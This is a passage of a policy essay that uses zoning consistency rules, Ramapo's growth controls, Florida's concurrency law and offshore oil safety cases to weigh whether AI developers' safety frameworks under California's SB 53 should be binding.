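Charles Haar, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, published two articles on the problem in 1955. *In Accordance with a Comprehensive Plan* examined how courts had read the phrase in its title. By Meck's account, it was the first work to document that many cities had zoned without any plan or study and that courts had upheld their zoning. Haar wrote, in a passage quoted in DiMento's *Improving Development Control Through Planning* (1978), that the plan might be the zoning ordinance itself, the general policy of the local authorities, or even "nothing more than a general feeling of fairness and rationality". An owner or neighbour could not be sure that a court would hold the city to any particular document.

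The other article, *The Master Plan*, examined what a plan was for. Haar found that most state planning laws described at length how to make one, by surveying present conditions, estimating future growth, setting goals, and coordinating the work of different departments. They were far less clear about what should happen once the plan was made. He concluded that this part of the law was only an exhortation, and that property owners and their lawyers could safely ignore it.

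He then considered what would change if the local council adopted the plan and had to follow it. The plan would be an unusual law because, like a constitution, it would only control the making of other laws. But a council can normally amend its plan in much the same way as any ordinance. A council that wanted to pass a zoning change contrary to the plan would first amend the plan, so the requirement "amounts merely to passing the law twice". This is why he called the plan an impermanent constitution.

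Haar still thought the extra step worthwhile, because a council that has to amend its plan openly must at least confront the long-range view it is setting aside. He suggested making amendment harder by requiring a two-thirds or three-quarters vote, as some states already did for a council to overrule its planning commission on public works.

He thought the plan was weak because both the statutes and the plans were too vague. A court cannot hold a city to a plan that commits it to nothing definite. He therefore wanted legislatures to give planners a minimum checklist, including expected population and jobs, goals for housing and transport, the space needed for each use, and desirable densities. Cities would also have to publish the studies behind their conclusions, so that owners and judges could see whether the recommendations made sense.

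Haar did not want the plan to settle every detail. He thought a plan full of lot lines and building setbacks would bore the public and overwhelm planners with daily business. Landowners would also lobby over it, as they already did over zoning, and might distort it. This conflicts somewhat with his wish for enforceable plans, since a court can check a number more easily than a principle. He proposed putting firm conclusions about goals and densities in the plan and leaving the means to the ordinances.

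### Oregon and California make the plan binding

Under a consistency requirement, zoning and other land-use decisions must conform to the comprehensive plan. Oregon and California both adopted consistency requirements in the early 1970s, in somewhat different ways.

In 1973, Oregon's planning act set up a state system, and the state's Supreme Court began to require zoning to be consistent with plans in *Fasano v. Board of County Commissioners*. The court stated the rule most firmly in *Baker v. City of Milwaukie* (1975), which DiMento quotes, calling the comprehensive plan the "controlling land use planning instrument for a city". Under *Baker*, a city that adopts a plan is responsible for carrying it out and must bring older, conflicting zoning into line. Zoning that allows more intensive use than the plan does is invalid. A dissenting judge thought the majority had stretched the statute,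 which he read as dealing only with statewide goals and having its own means of enforcement.

A later statute superseded *Fasano*, but Oregon's legislation keeps the requirement. Meck describes the system as it worked in 2000. Every city and county had to adopt a plan, and a state commission checked it against nineteen statewide goals. Once the commission "acknowledged" a plan that passed, local rules had to follow it. This system closely resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, with local governments in place of companies.

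California passed its consistency statute in 1971, and it took effect around the start of 1974. A zoning ordinance satisfies the law only if the city or county has officially adopted a general plan and the uses the ordinance allows are compatible with the plan's objectives, policies and programmes. If the council amends the plan, it must amend conflicting zoning within a reasonable time. Any resident or property owner has ninety days to sue over new zoning that conflicts with the plan. In *O'Loane v. O'Rourke* (1965), a California appeals court had already taken a view similar to that in *Baker*.

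Planners now often call the comprehensive plan a community's "constitution" for development, as White notes in *The Consistency Doctrine* (2013), a guide for the American Planning Association. The word suggests more permanence than California's statute provides. A council there can still change the plan and then rezone, as Haar described, but it cannot lawfully zone land for factories while the plan still calls for houses there.

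States also differ in whether individual permits, as well as zoning, must conform to the plan. According to White, California requires zoning to conform but may not let officials apply the plan's policies directly to a single project. A few states require individual permits to conform too. In Florida, a court ordered the demolition of finished and occupied town houses after finding that the rezonings and permits that allowed them conflicted with the plan's map of future land use.

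### Rules between advisory and binding

Many states take a position between advisory and binding. Virginia requires local governments to have a plan and give it "reasonable consideration", but they don't have to follow it. In North Carolina, as White described in 2013, a local government had to state whether a rezoning was consistent with its plan and why the decision was reasonable. It could still approve an inconsistent rezoning, and the courts could not review the statement.

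New Jersey makes it slightly harder to depart from the plan. A council may pass zoning that conflicts with the plan's land-use and housing parts only if a majority of its full membership, not just of those present, votes for it and the council records its reasons. Kentucky requires a substantive justification. Before changing the zoning map in a way that conflicts with the plan, officials must find either that the existing zoning is inappropriate and the new zoning appropriate, or that the area has changed in major ways the plan did not anticipate.

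English law has a similar presumption. A local authority must decide an application for planning permission in accordance with the development plan unless other matters relevant to planning, called material considerations, indicate otherwise. The authority does not have to amend the plan before departing from it. To keep plans current, the Town and Country Planning Act of 1947 required a review every five years, whereas American statutes, as Haar observed, generally allowed amendment "from time to time".

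Some American laws require a plan before zoning. Nebraska's counties, for example, may adopt zoning only after they have adopted a plan. Under a model statute that Meck drafted for the American Planning Association, a local government's land-use regulations become void if the state requires it to have a plan and it still has none six months after the deadline. Like the street plan of 1928, this rule places a condition on the regulator. Its immediate effect is to free builders from the regulations, and it protects the public only because the threat gives the council a strong reason to finish the plan.

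### Why the advisory plan lasted

Meck still counted the older approach as the majority view in 2000, although more and more legislatures were requiring separate plans. Ohio's Supreme Court took the traditional side again in *Apple Group v. Granger Township*, a decision Sullivan (2016) lamented in *When Will They Every Learn?*.

An advisory plan takes a council little money or work. The model planning act provided for unpaid commissioners, and its drafters knew that cities were short of money and that officials seldom saw the point of planning. A binding plan needs better studies and more exact wording, and the council must revise its zoning whenever it conflicts with the plan. Wisconsin's legislature passed a consistency law in 1999 and gave local governments until 2010 to prepare.

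Haar noted that a plan also made a city's zoning easier to defend, because it suggested that officials had studied the facts and were not singling out one owner. Because the plan was only advisory, a council could cite it when it helped and ignore it when it did not. This is probably the closest parallel with a voluntary safety framework, which a company can present as evidence of care without giving anyone a way to enforce it.

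There was also a respectable argument for discretion. Haar quotes Bassett's warning that it would "work disastrously" if a commission had to persuade the legislature before altering its own plan. Cities change, and a plan that officials cannot easily correct may hold them to old mistakes. Tarlock's *Consistency with Adopted Land Use Plans As a Standard of Judicial Review* (1975) argued against having courts judge zoning by its consistency with the plan, and examined the planners' claim that their expertise justified overriding private developers' choices. If plans are poor, binding councils to them makes decisions more predictable without making them better. The Oregon rulings cannot settle that objection because they address only a city's duty to follow its plan and do not assess the plan's quality.

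Finally, hardly anyone could enforce an advisory plan. Most building never reaches a court because, according to *Planning Law in the 1990's*, a developer usually proposes something that fits the local rules, gets a permit and builds. Disputes arise when a town relaxes its rules for a particular project and the neighbours object. They can ask a court to strike down the change, often arguing that it departs from the comprehensive plan. Where courts treat the plan as advice, that argument is not enough on its own, so the people with the strongest interest in the plan have no right to insist on it. A Maryland court held in 1977, for example, that rezoning land from single-family to multiple-family housing is not invalid solely because it conflicts with the plan.

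### From councils to AI developers

A developer with a safety framework is like a city council, because it writes the plan and then makes the decisions the plan is supposed to govern. It is also like a builder, because its own activity creates the danger. In a city, the council and the builder are usually different parties. Even where the plan is only advisory, a builder must satisfy a zoning ordinance and get a permit from someone else. Under SB 53, a developer does not need similar approval from an official before a release.

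The case for enforcement is in one respect stronger for AI companies than for city councils. A company that releases a model before its safeguards are ready collects the revenue itself, whereas when a council breaks its plan to please a landowner, most of the profit from the new building goes to the landowner. A company can also amend its framework in private, while the model acts required a public hearing before a city adopted its plan or its zoning. Haar complained that a council could escape its plan by passing the law twice. A developer under SB 53 can escape its framework more easily, because it may announce an amendment after acting on it.

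Another argument for requiring consistency with a city plan applies less well to safety frameworks. A city uses public power to restrict what people do with their property, and a binding plan helps protect owners from arbitrary or unequal treatment. A company that adopts a safety framework restricts only itself, so nobody needs that kind of protection from its inconsistency. The case for binding the company has to rest on the harm its models might do to others. That is a good reason for a law, but a framework should be binding only to the extent that following it would reduce the harm.

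Enforcing a safety framework would also be harder. Neighbours can read the plan, attend the hearing on a rezoning and see the building go up. Protecting their homes gives them a reason to pay a lawyer to sue within California's ninety-day limit. The possible victims of an AI catastrophe are scattered, and most would not know that a model had shown dangerous capabilities in a test. Letting residents sue alongside the Attorney General would add little unless the law also gave them access to the facts, and some of those facts, such as how a developer protects a model's weights, are dangerous to publish.

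Courts can also measure land use more easily than AI safety. Arizona's law treats zoning as conforming to the land-use part of the plan if the uses and densities it proposes fall within the plan's ranges. A judge can compare the homes per acre in the zoning with those in the plan. It is much harder to decide whether a model gives "significant" help to someone building a weapon, or whether a monitor is good enough. Haar's 1955 diagnosis applies here with little change: making a framework binding will not accomplish much if it is too indefinite for an outsider to tell when the company has broken it.

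The remedies also differ. A court can order an illegal building torn down, though at great expense. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Penalties after the fact are therefore a poorer substitute for advance review of AI models than of buildings, at least where the danger is theft or open release.

A rule from land-use law would address the problem of late amendments. In Delaware's New Castle County, officials must judge an application for a development permit under the plan and standards in force when the owner filed it, even if the county has since changed them. The rule protects builders from a council that tightens its requirements partway through, but a similar rule for AI could stop developers from loosening their own frameworks. The company in the invented case, whose model passed test X on 1 March,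 would have to meet the framework in force when testing began, and a rewrite that evening would apply only to its next model. A legislature would need to let safety improvements take effect at once, since the rule would otherwise delay them too.

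## Building permits that wait for public services: Ramapo and Florida

A consistency requirement makes a building fit the plan, but the building may still go up years before the sewers and roads it needs. Some American governments addressed this by making permits depend on public services. If someone wants to build houses, certain services must be in place first, which makes this the planning rule closest to an if-then commitment. Ramapo, a suburban town about 35 miles north-west of New York City, adopted a well-known version in 1969. Florida wrote a similar rule, called concurrency, into state law in 1985.

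### Fifteen points for a permit

Ramapo grew quickly once a new bridge over the Hudson put it within commuting distance of New York City. The population outside its villages rose by 78.5% between 1960 and 1966, according to the New York Court of Appeals' *Golden v. Planning Board of Ramapo* (1972). The town adopted a master plan in 1966, followed by a six-year budget for public works and a programme for the following twelve years. In 1969 it amended its zoning to require a special permit for subdividing land for housing, which developers could get only with 15 of a possible 23 points.

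*The Control of Urban Growth* (Valla, 1977) reprints the proposed ordinance with its full scale. The table applies that scale to an invented site whose owner wants to build twenty houses in 1970.

| Service | Points available | The invented site | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewers | 5 for public sewers; 3 for a small treatment plant or, in the district with the largest lots, an approved septic system | Small treatment plant | 3 |
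| Drainage | 5 for all the required capacity, falling in steps to 1 at 50% and 0 below that | 85% of capacity | 3 |
| Park, recreation ground or school site | 5 within a quarter of a mile; 3 within half a mile; 1 within a mile | 0.4 miles away | 3 |
| Main road with curbs and sidewalks | 5 for direct access; 3 within half a mile; 1 within a mile | 0.8 miles away | 1 |
| Fire station | 3 within a mile; 1 within two miles | 1.5 miles away | 1 |
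| Total | 23 | | 11 |

The site is four points short. Suppose the town has scheduled a public sewer for 1975, which will add two points, and a main road along the edge of the site for 1978, which will add four. The site will have 13 points in 1975 and 17 in 1978, so the town board grants a permit in 1970 that takes effect in 1978. The owner may sell the right to build or apply for a lower tax assessment while the land stands idle.

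The owner can also pay to start sooner. Upgrading the drainage to full capacity adds two points, so the total reaches 15 points when the sewer arrives in 1975. Extending the main road to the site raises the total to 15 immediately, provided the owner guarantees the work with a deposit or a bond.

Ramapo's rule was easy to check. The ordinance measured distances from each house lot, so a large estate could not qualify just because one corner touched a park. But the points were interchangeable. A site with no approved sewage arrangement and no fire station within two miles could still reach the required 15 points if its drainage, park and road all earned full marks. An if-then commitment does not normally let strength in one area make up for weakness in another, and a scorecard for AI developers should not either, because good filters against misuse do nothing to stop a thief from copying a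 model's weights.

The board could also waive the requirement by granting a variance, and it often did. According to the figures Valla reproduces, by June 1974 it had issued 71 special permits covering 991 lots and granted 146 variances covering 648 lots. It had refused only 12 variances. About 40% of the approved lots therefore received a waiver, and about nine in ten variance applications succeeded. Successful applications averaged 10.57 points, only slightly more than the 9.49 for refused ones, but they were smaller, averaging about four lots compared with nine.

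The scheme may still have slowed building. Valla reports that the town was approving about 350 building permits a year by 1975, down from 620 before 1969, though changes in the housing market could also explain some or all of the drop.

### The court accepts a temporary wait

Landowners and builders challenged the scheme. They argued that state law let a town regulate how people used land but not when they built on it, and that a wait of up to 18 years amounted to taking their property.

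The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld the ordinance in 1972 by five votes to two. The majority held that the town had the necessary power under the state's zoning law, which listed adequate roads, sewers, schools and parks among the purposes of zoning. The majority accepted the long wait because the restriction was temporary. The town had committed itself to building the services, owners could shorten the wait at their own expense, and every owner would get a permit by the last year of the 18-year programme.

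The weak point was that nobody could hold Ramapo to its construction schedule, so an owner might wait years for a sewer that the town then postponed. The majority recognised this risk but assumed the town would act in good faith, and told owners to return to court if it defaulted.

Judge Breitel, dissenting, thought a single town had no right to make building permits wait for public services. He argued that if many suburbs copied Ramapo, they could together shut out city families who needed homes. He also thought the plan was unrealistic, because Americans had usually moved first and public services had followed.

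His worry about exclusion had some basis. Ramapo had ended the general right to build multifamily housing in 1966, and Valla cites an estimate that 65% of its vacant residential land was reserved for lots of 25,000 square feet or more. The majority answered that the town was also providing low-income housing, which Valla counts at 198 units. The shortage of services was real and nobody contested it in court, but a rule that makes newcomers wait will also attract support from residents who just want fewer of them.

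### How Ramapo changed its mind

The town later repealed the point system and eventually reversed its policy almost completely. Huennekens (2023), in *Learning from Land Use Reforms*, traces the change in Monsey, in the centre of the town. A growing ultra-Orthodox Jewish community there needed homes within walking distance of a synagogue. Some families illegally divided single-family houses into several dwellings, and officials ignored this for at least a decade. The point system applied to new subdivisions, so people could move into these converted houses without anyone assessing the sewers or roads.

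In 1986 Ramapo created a zone where owners could convert a house into three dwellings. The town now allows up to six there on a lot of 10,000 square feet. Residents who objected formed five new villages, which took over zoning within their own borders. *Whatever Happened To Ramapo?* (Steins, 2003) quotes an article's observation that the hopes of 1966 had "bumped up against nearly four decades of political reality".

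The original concern about services remained after the point system ended. Huennekens found that denser building in a suburb needs extra investment in infrastructure. But Ramapo's population had changed, and so had what residents wanted from the town government. The 1972 judgment established that the town could make builders wait, but it could not require later town boards to keep doing so.

### Florida gives the plan teeth

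In 1975 Florida required every city and county to adopt a comprehensive plan, but it did not yet require anyone to follow the plan. Neighbours could rarely sue over a project that departed from it, because they had to show a special injury, different in kind from what the rest of the community suffered. By the early 1980s many people regarded the act as a failure. In 1984 campaigners for a right to sue came within a few thousand signatures of putting the question to voters, and the legislature passed the Growth Management Act the following year.

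The new law imposed two duties on local governments, consistency and concurrency. Consistency meant that they had to submit their plans for state approval, and that every development order (the official decision allowing a project) had to match the approved plan. If a project harmed someone's protected interests, that person could sue to stop it. Concurrency meant that a local government could approve a project only if roads, sewers, parks and other services would be able to handle it and still meet the standard set in the plan.

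The Florida District Court of Appeal's *Pinecrest Lakes, Inc. v. Shidel* (2001) shows how far the first duty could go. A developer owned 500 acres in Martin County and had built single-family houses on most of it. In 1995 the county let it build 136 apartments in 19 two-storey buildings on the last 21 acres. The project's 6.5 homes an acre were within the plan's limit of eight. But the plan's "tiering policy" required any new project next to an existing neighbourhood of lower density to start with a strip of comparable density and compatible building types, as deep as the neighbours' first row of lots. The developer had left no such strip.

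Karen Shidel, who lived in a neighbouring house, sued with others. The trial judge reviewed only the county's own record and ruled for the developer. Shidel appealed, and the developer started building without waiting for the result. As work began, she warned it in writing that she would seek demolition if she won. In 1997 the appeal court ordered a new trial, at which the judge had to decide for himself whether the project matched the plan. The developer carried on building, and tenants moved in.

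The developer lost the second trial. The apartments beside the boundary had 6.6 homes an acre, compared with 0.94 on the other side, and the judge said that nobody could look at photographs of the two and call them compatible. By then three of the eight-unit buildings were finished, two of them occupied, and two more were at least half built. The judge ordered the developer to remove all five and barred it from building the rest. The appeal court upheld the order in full.

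### What demolition adds to a fine

The developer asked to pay damages instead of demolishing the buildings. It estimated that it would lose $3.3 million from demolition, while Shidel's house had lost less than $26,000 in value. Even compensating every bordering homeowner would have cost just under $300,000, about a tenth of what the buildings were worth.

The Florida District Court of Appeal rejected the comparison because the more a developer spent on an unlawful project, the more unfair demolition would look. That would favour whoever broke the plan on the largest scale, and rich developers could "buy their way out of compliance". Unlike a small fine, an order to remove the building takes the profit away and gives the next developer a strong reason to wait until a court has settled the matter.

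For AI, the nearest equivalent would be an order to withdraw a model until the promised safeguard works. Such an order would cost a large company far more than a penalty under SB 53, because it would earn nothing from the model in the meantime.

But the threat works only if companies believe it. The appeal court called the question unprecedented in Florida, so the developer could reasonably have doubted that any judge would carry out the threat. Martin County also issued building permits while the case was pending. A rule suspending those permits until the judgment would have saved the developer money and spared the tenants from having to move.

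Enforcement was also fragile, because the entire order depended on one neighbour who was willing to litigate for about six years. The trial judge held that the homeowners' association had no right to sue and found no evidence that the only other individual plaintiff had lost any property value.

*Court Orders Developer to Tear Down Five Apartment Buildings* (2001) reports that 1000 Friends of Florida, an activist group, hailed the decision as a landmark for growth management, while some people suggested changing the law. A more lasting complaint is that plans are vague. The Florida law blog Land Use and Local Government Law and Litigation argues that every complex plan in the state contains some subjective provision that an opponent can use to defeat any project. That is probably an exaggeration, but vague provisions are a real problem. In Pinecrest Lakes, the breach was clear from the density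 figures. If the two densities had been close, the case would have depended on whether the buildings were "compatible", and the developer would have had much less warning of what the law required.

### When spare capacity is in the wrong place

Concurrency avoided some of that vagueness, at least for roads. Engineers can count the cars on a road, estimate how many more a project will add and compare the total with the standard in the plan.

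The rule's exactness could encourage the sprawl that the law was meant to control, and critics often blamed the rule for this. Roads in built-up areas were already busy, so a project there was likely to fail the test, while the same project on the edge of town could pass because the roads were still empty. This gave builders a reason to move outwards, where residents would have to drive further. The test measured congestion near each project reasonably well, but it did not count the traffic that the overall pattern of building would create.

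In 2011 Florida's Community Planning Act made concurrency optional for roads, parks and schools. Supporters argued that local governments should make these decisions, and that state mandates were holding back construction and jobs after the housing crash. The legislature kept the requirement for sewers, solid waste, drainage and drinking water. One plausible reason is that a home without water or sewage disposal is unfit to live in, whereas people put up with traffic and crowded schools. If so, a precondition is most likely to last where almost everyone can see what happens without it, and requirements for safeguards against an AI catastrophe are less likely to last, because a model released without those safeguards may cause no visible harm for years, or ever.

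### From sewers to safeguards

An engineer can predict the load on a sewer from the number of houses, but people trying to get past a model's filters change their methods, so a filter that blocked 99% of attacks in testing may block far fewer a month after release. A law could still specify things that outsiders can count, such as the hours that independent experts spend attacking a safeguard and the number of times they succeed. These would be useful minimum conditions, similar to Ramapo's measure of distance to the fire station, which showed that a station was nearby but not how well its crew could fight a fire.

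Someone must also decide what an unclear requirement means. The developer in Pinecrest Lakes asked the judges to defer to the county's reading of its own plan. They refused because the legislature had required counties to comply with their plans and had given them no discretion over whether to do so. The same reasoning would suit a law that requires AI companies to follow their frameworks. If courts accepted any arguable reading a company gave of its own thresholds, the company could escape a requirement without even amending it. Judges would need technical help to interpret those thresholds, though.

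A precondition would in one respect be fairer to AI developers than Ramapo's was to landowners, who usually had to wait for the town to build the sewer. AI developers build most of their own safeguards and can shorten the wait by starting earlier. The main exception is protecting model weights from the most capable states, which RAND thought would probably require government help. If a law made release depend on such protection, a developer would also have to wait for a public body that might fall behind.

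Ramapo dealt with that risk by setting a final date after which the owner could build whether or not the services had arrived. This was a tolerable compromise because a late sewer is a nuisance that a town can fix later. A similar deadline would make little sense for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the danger would be just as great the day after it passed. If a safeguard depends on the government, a better rule would set a deadline for the government's share of the work and hold the model back until the safeguard exists.

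## Offshore oil and gas: a British operating condition and an American voluntary code

Offshore oil and gas is closer than housing to the dangers that AI safety frameworks address, because a failure on a platform can kill most of the people aboard in a single night. Britain and the United States have often regulated the same offshore companies, but they chose different rules. Since the end of November 1995, no company has been allowed to operate an installation in British waters until the regulator has accepted a safety case for it. The American regulator began promoting safety management programmes in 1991 but did not require them until October 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

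### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a large North Sea production platform operated by a subsidiary of Occidental Petroleum, and killed 167 men. A week later the government set up a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, and published his report on 12 November 1990, according to the minister's statement in Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament. Vielvoye (1990) counted 106 recommendations. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the central recommendation was that the operator or owner of every installation should prepare a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance.

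The government made the regulations in November 1992, and they took effect on 31 May 1993. They included a transitional period until 30 November 1995, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Platforms could therefore keep producing while companies wrote their cases and HSE assessed them. Hudson called this a huge task in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*. An AI law that required approval would also have to deal with models already in use. A grace period would avoid switching them all off at once, but would let them run without review while it lasted.

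### What the operator submits and what HSE accepts

Each installation needs its own safety case. The operator must show that it has adequate systems for managing health and safety, and that it has taken, or will take, measures to reduce the risk to people from major accidents to the lowest level that is "reasonably practicable". In British law, this roughly means that a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Many operators support their cases with quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how often each kind of accident will happen and how many people it will kill.

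The company decides how to meet that standard but cannot choose the standard itself. Baily (1996) explained in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that other regulations beneath the safety case set goals for matters such as preventing fires and explosions. SB 53, by comparison, lets a developer set its own limits as well as its own methods.

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced the 1992 rules but still bar the operator of a production installation from starting work until HSE has accepted its safety case. The operator must send the case to HSE at least six months before starting, unless HSE allows a shorter period.

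According to HSE's 1995 evaluation, assessors of the early cases normally discussed a concern informally first, then sent the company a written "issue note" if they were not satisfied. The company had to resolve a Level 1 issue before HSE could accept the case, while a Level 2 issue might prevent acceptance. By the end of March 1995, HSE had sent 13 notes at Level 1 and 575 at Level 2, and companies had resolved most of them. In the sample that HSE analysed, almost 45% of the notes concerned engineering, about 40% the analysis of hazards and risks, and the remaining 15% management. Companies' responses included installing new equipment and improving the fire protection of escape routes.

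Acceptance gives the operator permission to run the installation. It does not certify that no accident will happen, and the operator remains responsible for safety. In a survey of 1,102 workers, more than one in five wrongly believed that HSE was responsible for producing the safety cases.

A safety case can also be accepted before every safeguard is finished, because it may rely on work the operator has planned but not yet done. The developer in the invented example might likewise win acceptance before its monitor was ready, if it could show that the risk in the meantime was low enough.

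The operator has to keep its case up to date and review the whole of it thoroughly at least every five years. Some revisions can take effect without HSE's acceptance under the 2005 regulations, but the operator needs acceptance before it makes a material change. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer makes the change first and explains it afterwards.

Timing was harder for planned platforms. The 1992 regulations required a safety case at the design stage, and HSE had received 13 of these by March 1995. It concluded that companies needed a better balance between giving enough detail and submitting early enough in the project. A detailed case may arrive when the design is already expensive to change, while an early one may contain little to assess. Proposals for safety cases before AI training involve the same trade-off.

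### An American code that companies could ignore

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated American offshore drilling, had relied on detailed rules about equipment. In 1990 the Marine Board of the National Research Council, which advises the government, criticised this prescriptive approach. BSEE's *Latest SEMs News*, the regulator's history, traces the later programme to that finding. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government New slant on safety* (1996) reports that two studies had concluded that operators concentrated on complying with the rules instead of looking systematically for all the risks in their operations. MMS also thought that equipment had become so reliable that most accidents now came from human or organisational failures.

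In July 1991 the US Minerals Management Service (MMS) introduced the idea of a safety and environmental management programme. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, worked with MMS on a code for such programmes and published it in May 1993 as Recommended Practice 75. Operators following the code analyse their hazards, write operating procedures, train their staff, maintain critical equipment and control changes to their facilities. The code also covers emergencies, incident investigations and audits of the programme. In 1994 MMS announced that an operator following the code would meet "the spirit and intent" of its own proposal, according to MMS's *SEMP* (2008).

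MMS then spent more than a decade encouraging companies to adopt the code through letters, seminars and workshops, without requiring them to. The official case for keeping it voluntary came largely from the Marine Board's diagnosis that companies had become too used to following rules, which suggested that they might treat another rule as just another box to tick. In 1996 MMS gave operators another year to refine their programmes. Companies later claimed that as recently as 2003 MMS had judged that the voluntary approach was working well.

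BOEMRE, the regulator's successor, gave a different account of those years in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), the notice that made the code compulsory. It wrote that the agency had publicly argued for a rule since 1993. Yet in August 2008 the agency was still asking for voluntary adoption on its website. It may have wanted a rule and settled for persuasion, but after it had discussed one for fifteen years without adopting it, companies had little reason to think a rule was imminent.

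Persuasion worked well at first. In 1998, operators responsible for 98% of production on the federal offshore territory reported having a programme. By 2006 the figure had fallen to about 60%. In 2009, 54% of operators had one, but that figure counts companies rather than production, so it can't be compared with the earlier ones. Some of the 2009 programmes also left out parts of the code. The decline is a warning about voluntary AI frameworks, because the 1998 figure would have made a law seem unnecessary.

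### The rule that came after the disaster

MMS gave notice in May 2006 that it was considering a compulsory programme. Its proposed rule, *Safety and Environmental Management Systems for Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas* (2009), would have required only four parts of the code, covering hazard analysis, changes to facilities, operating procedures and the condition of equipment.

Most of the companies and individuals who commented wanted the programme to remain voluntary. They argued that the industry's record was excellent, that the rule would add paperwork, and that it would prevent no more accidents than the voluntary programme did. According to BOEMRE's summary of their joint comments, the Offshore Operators Committee and American Petroleum Institute (2009) argued that companies would have to rewrite existing programmes without making anyone safer. This objection had some merit, since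 a company that had already adopted the full code would have had to adapt it to a rule based on four parts of it.

The Deepwater Horizon exploded on 20 April 2010, and the agency published its final rule on 15 October. The rule now required the entire code and gave operators a year to comply. The agency based its case on the disaster and on its review of 33 accident panel investigations, 1,443 incident analyses and 3,132 notices of violations, which found that human factors caused more of the problems than equipment failure did. But the sequence supports an observation by the head of HSE's offshore division, Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, that it often takes a major accident to make industry and government confront weaknesses in the rules.

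The years of voluntary use were not entirely wasted, because they left the agency with a detailed text, written by the industry, that it could make law within six months. Safety frameworks might serve the same purpose for AI if legislators decide which of their provisions to require of every developer.

The American rule is binding, but the agency does not have to accept an operator's programme before drilling begins. The operator must have its programme audited, by outsiders or by its own qualified staff, and send the results to the agency. If the agency finds violations, it can issue a formal notice, seek civil penalties or, in serious cases, remove the company's right to operate. The cost is modest for an oil company. BOEMRE estimated that a small operator with no existing programme would spend $147,000 to set one up and $80,000 a year to maintain it, while a large operator would spend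 about $1.7 million a year.

According to BOEMRE, every high-activity operator already had a programme, so the rule mainly extended the practice to smaller companies. BP, one of the largest operators in the Gulf of Mexico, presumably had one in April 2010. If so, requiring operators to adopt the code would not have been enough to prevent the disaster that led to the rule.

### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

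The Deepwater Horizon was finishing BP's Macondo exploratory well, in about 5,000 feet of water, when oil and gas escaped up the well and exploded. Eleven crew members died, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the sea. *Changing Business as Usual*, from the official inquiry by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, blamed management failures at BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. Halliburton, for instance, supplied cement to seal the well after similar mixtures had repeatedly failed its own laboratory tests.

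A survey of the rig a few weeks earlier had found it "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management", although 46% of the crew thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. BP reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, but the National Commission concluded that the company had focused on the safety of individual workers and neglected the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by treating a fall in the number of harmful answers its filters block as evidence that its models are under control.

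American law did have a kind of approval condition for oil spill response plans. BP had a 582-page plan for the whole Gulf and a 52-page plan for the Deepwater Horizon site. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus as a local* reported that the regional plan, dated 2009, named as a wildlife expert a professor who had died in 2005. The plan also listed walruses, sea otters and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though none of them lives there. Some phone numbers for marine specialists were wrong, and the numbers for two offices that help stranded animals were out of service.

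In *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, the campaign group PEER made the more serious complaint that the government had approved the plan even though it had no information about how to cope with a deepwater blowout, which was the accident that happened.

Other oil companies were similarly careless. Five companies had submitted plans of more than 500 pages each with their applications to drill in deep water, according to a press summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Three of the plans included the dead professor's phone number, and four discussed protecting walruses. All five companies assured the government that they could handle a spill much larger than the one then spreading across the Gulf, and MMS approved every plan. The companies had complied with the law on paper, but the approval condition had not made them prepare for a large spill.

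The sociologist Lee Clarke had described such plans a decade earlier in *Mission Improbable* (1999), where he called them "fantasy documents". An organisation writes them for disasters so rare or so large that it has little relevant experience to draw on, often by treating them as bigger versions of something it does know how to handle. The plans mainly serve to persuade the public and officials that experts have the danger under control, though the planners may well believe what they have written. Clarke's examples included plans for large oil spills and for civil defence in a nuclear war.

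AI safety frameworks could easily become fantasy documents, since no developer has yet had to contain a catastrophe caused by its model. A regulator can reduce that risk by testing parts of a plan instead of just reading it. A few phone calls would have exposed the errors in BP's list of experts. At an AI company, an official could make an unannounced request for staff to shut down a model, or check whether the person named to take charge in an emergency still works there.

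MMS would have struggled to do much of this. Michael Bromwich, who ran the agency after the disaster, told a congressional committee that it had been "starved for resources" throughout its 28 years. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government Bromwich in the spotlight* reported that the agency had about 58 inspectors for more than 3,000 facilities and rigs in the Gulf alone. An approval condition requires the company to wait, but does not ensure that an overstretched official reads 582 pages carefully.

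### Whether safety cases made platforms safer

The most direct British evidence comes from 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough data to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. The estimates implied four deaths a year across all 13 before the work and 1.19 after it, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement.

These figures are forecasts from risk assessments, not counts of accidents or gas leaks. They cover a small selection of installations, and the reduction depends on the operators completing the work. Still, they suggest that the process identified dangerous platforms and specific ways to improve them, which is useful even if the exact percentage is wrong.

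The regulations were also only one of the reasons companies changed. HSE thought it very probable that the reduction had several causes, including other laws and the industry's own response to Piper Alpha. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. Since Cullen had recommended safety cases, some companies had probably acted early because they expected the law to follow, so changes made before the regulations may still have been a response to them.

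HSE saw an indirect benefit in the gate, because companies that expect an outsider to probe their reasoning have a strong incentive to do the analysis properly beforehand. HSE thought this effect might be as great as that of the issue notes, but could not measure it. Some people in the industry believed that the process had produced a mountain of paper with no real gain in safety.

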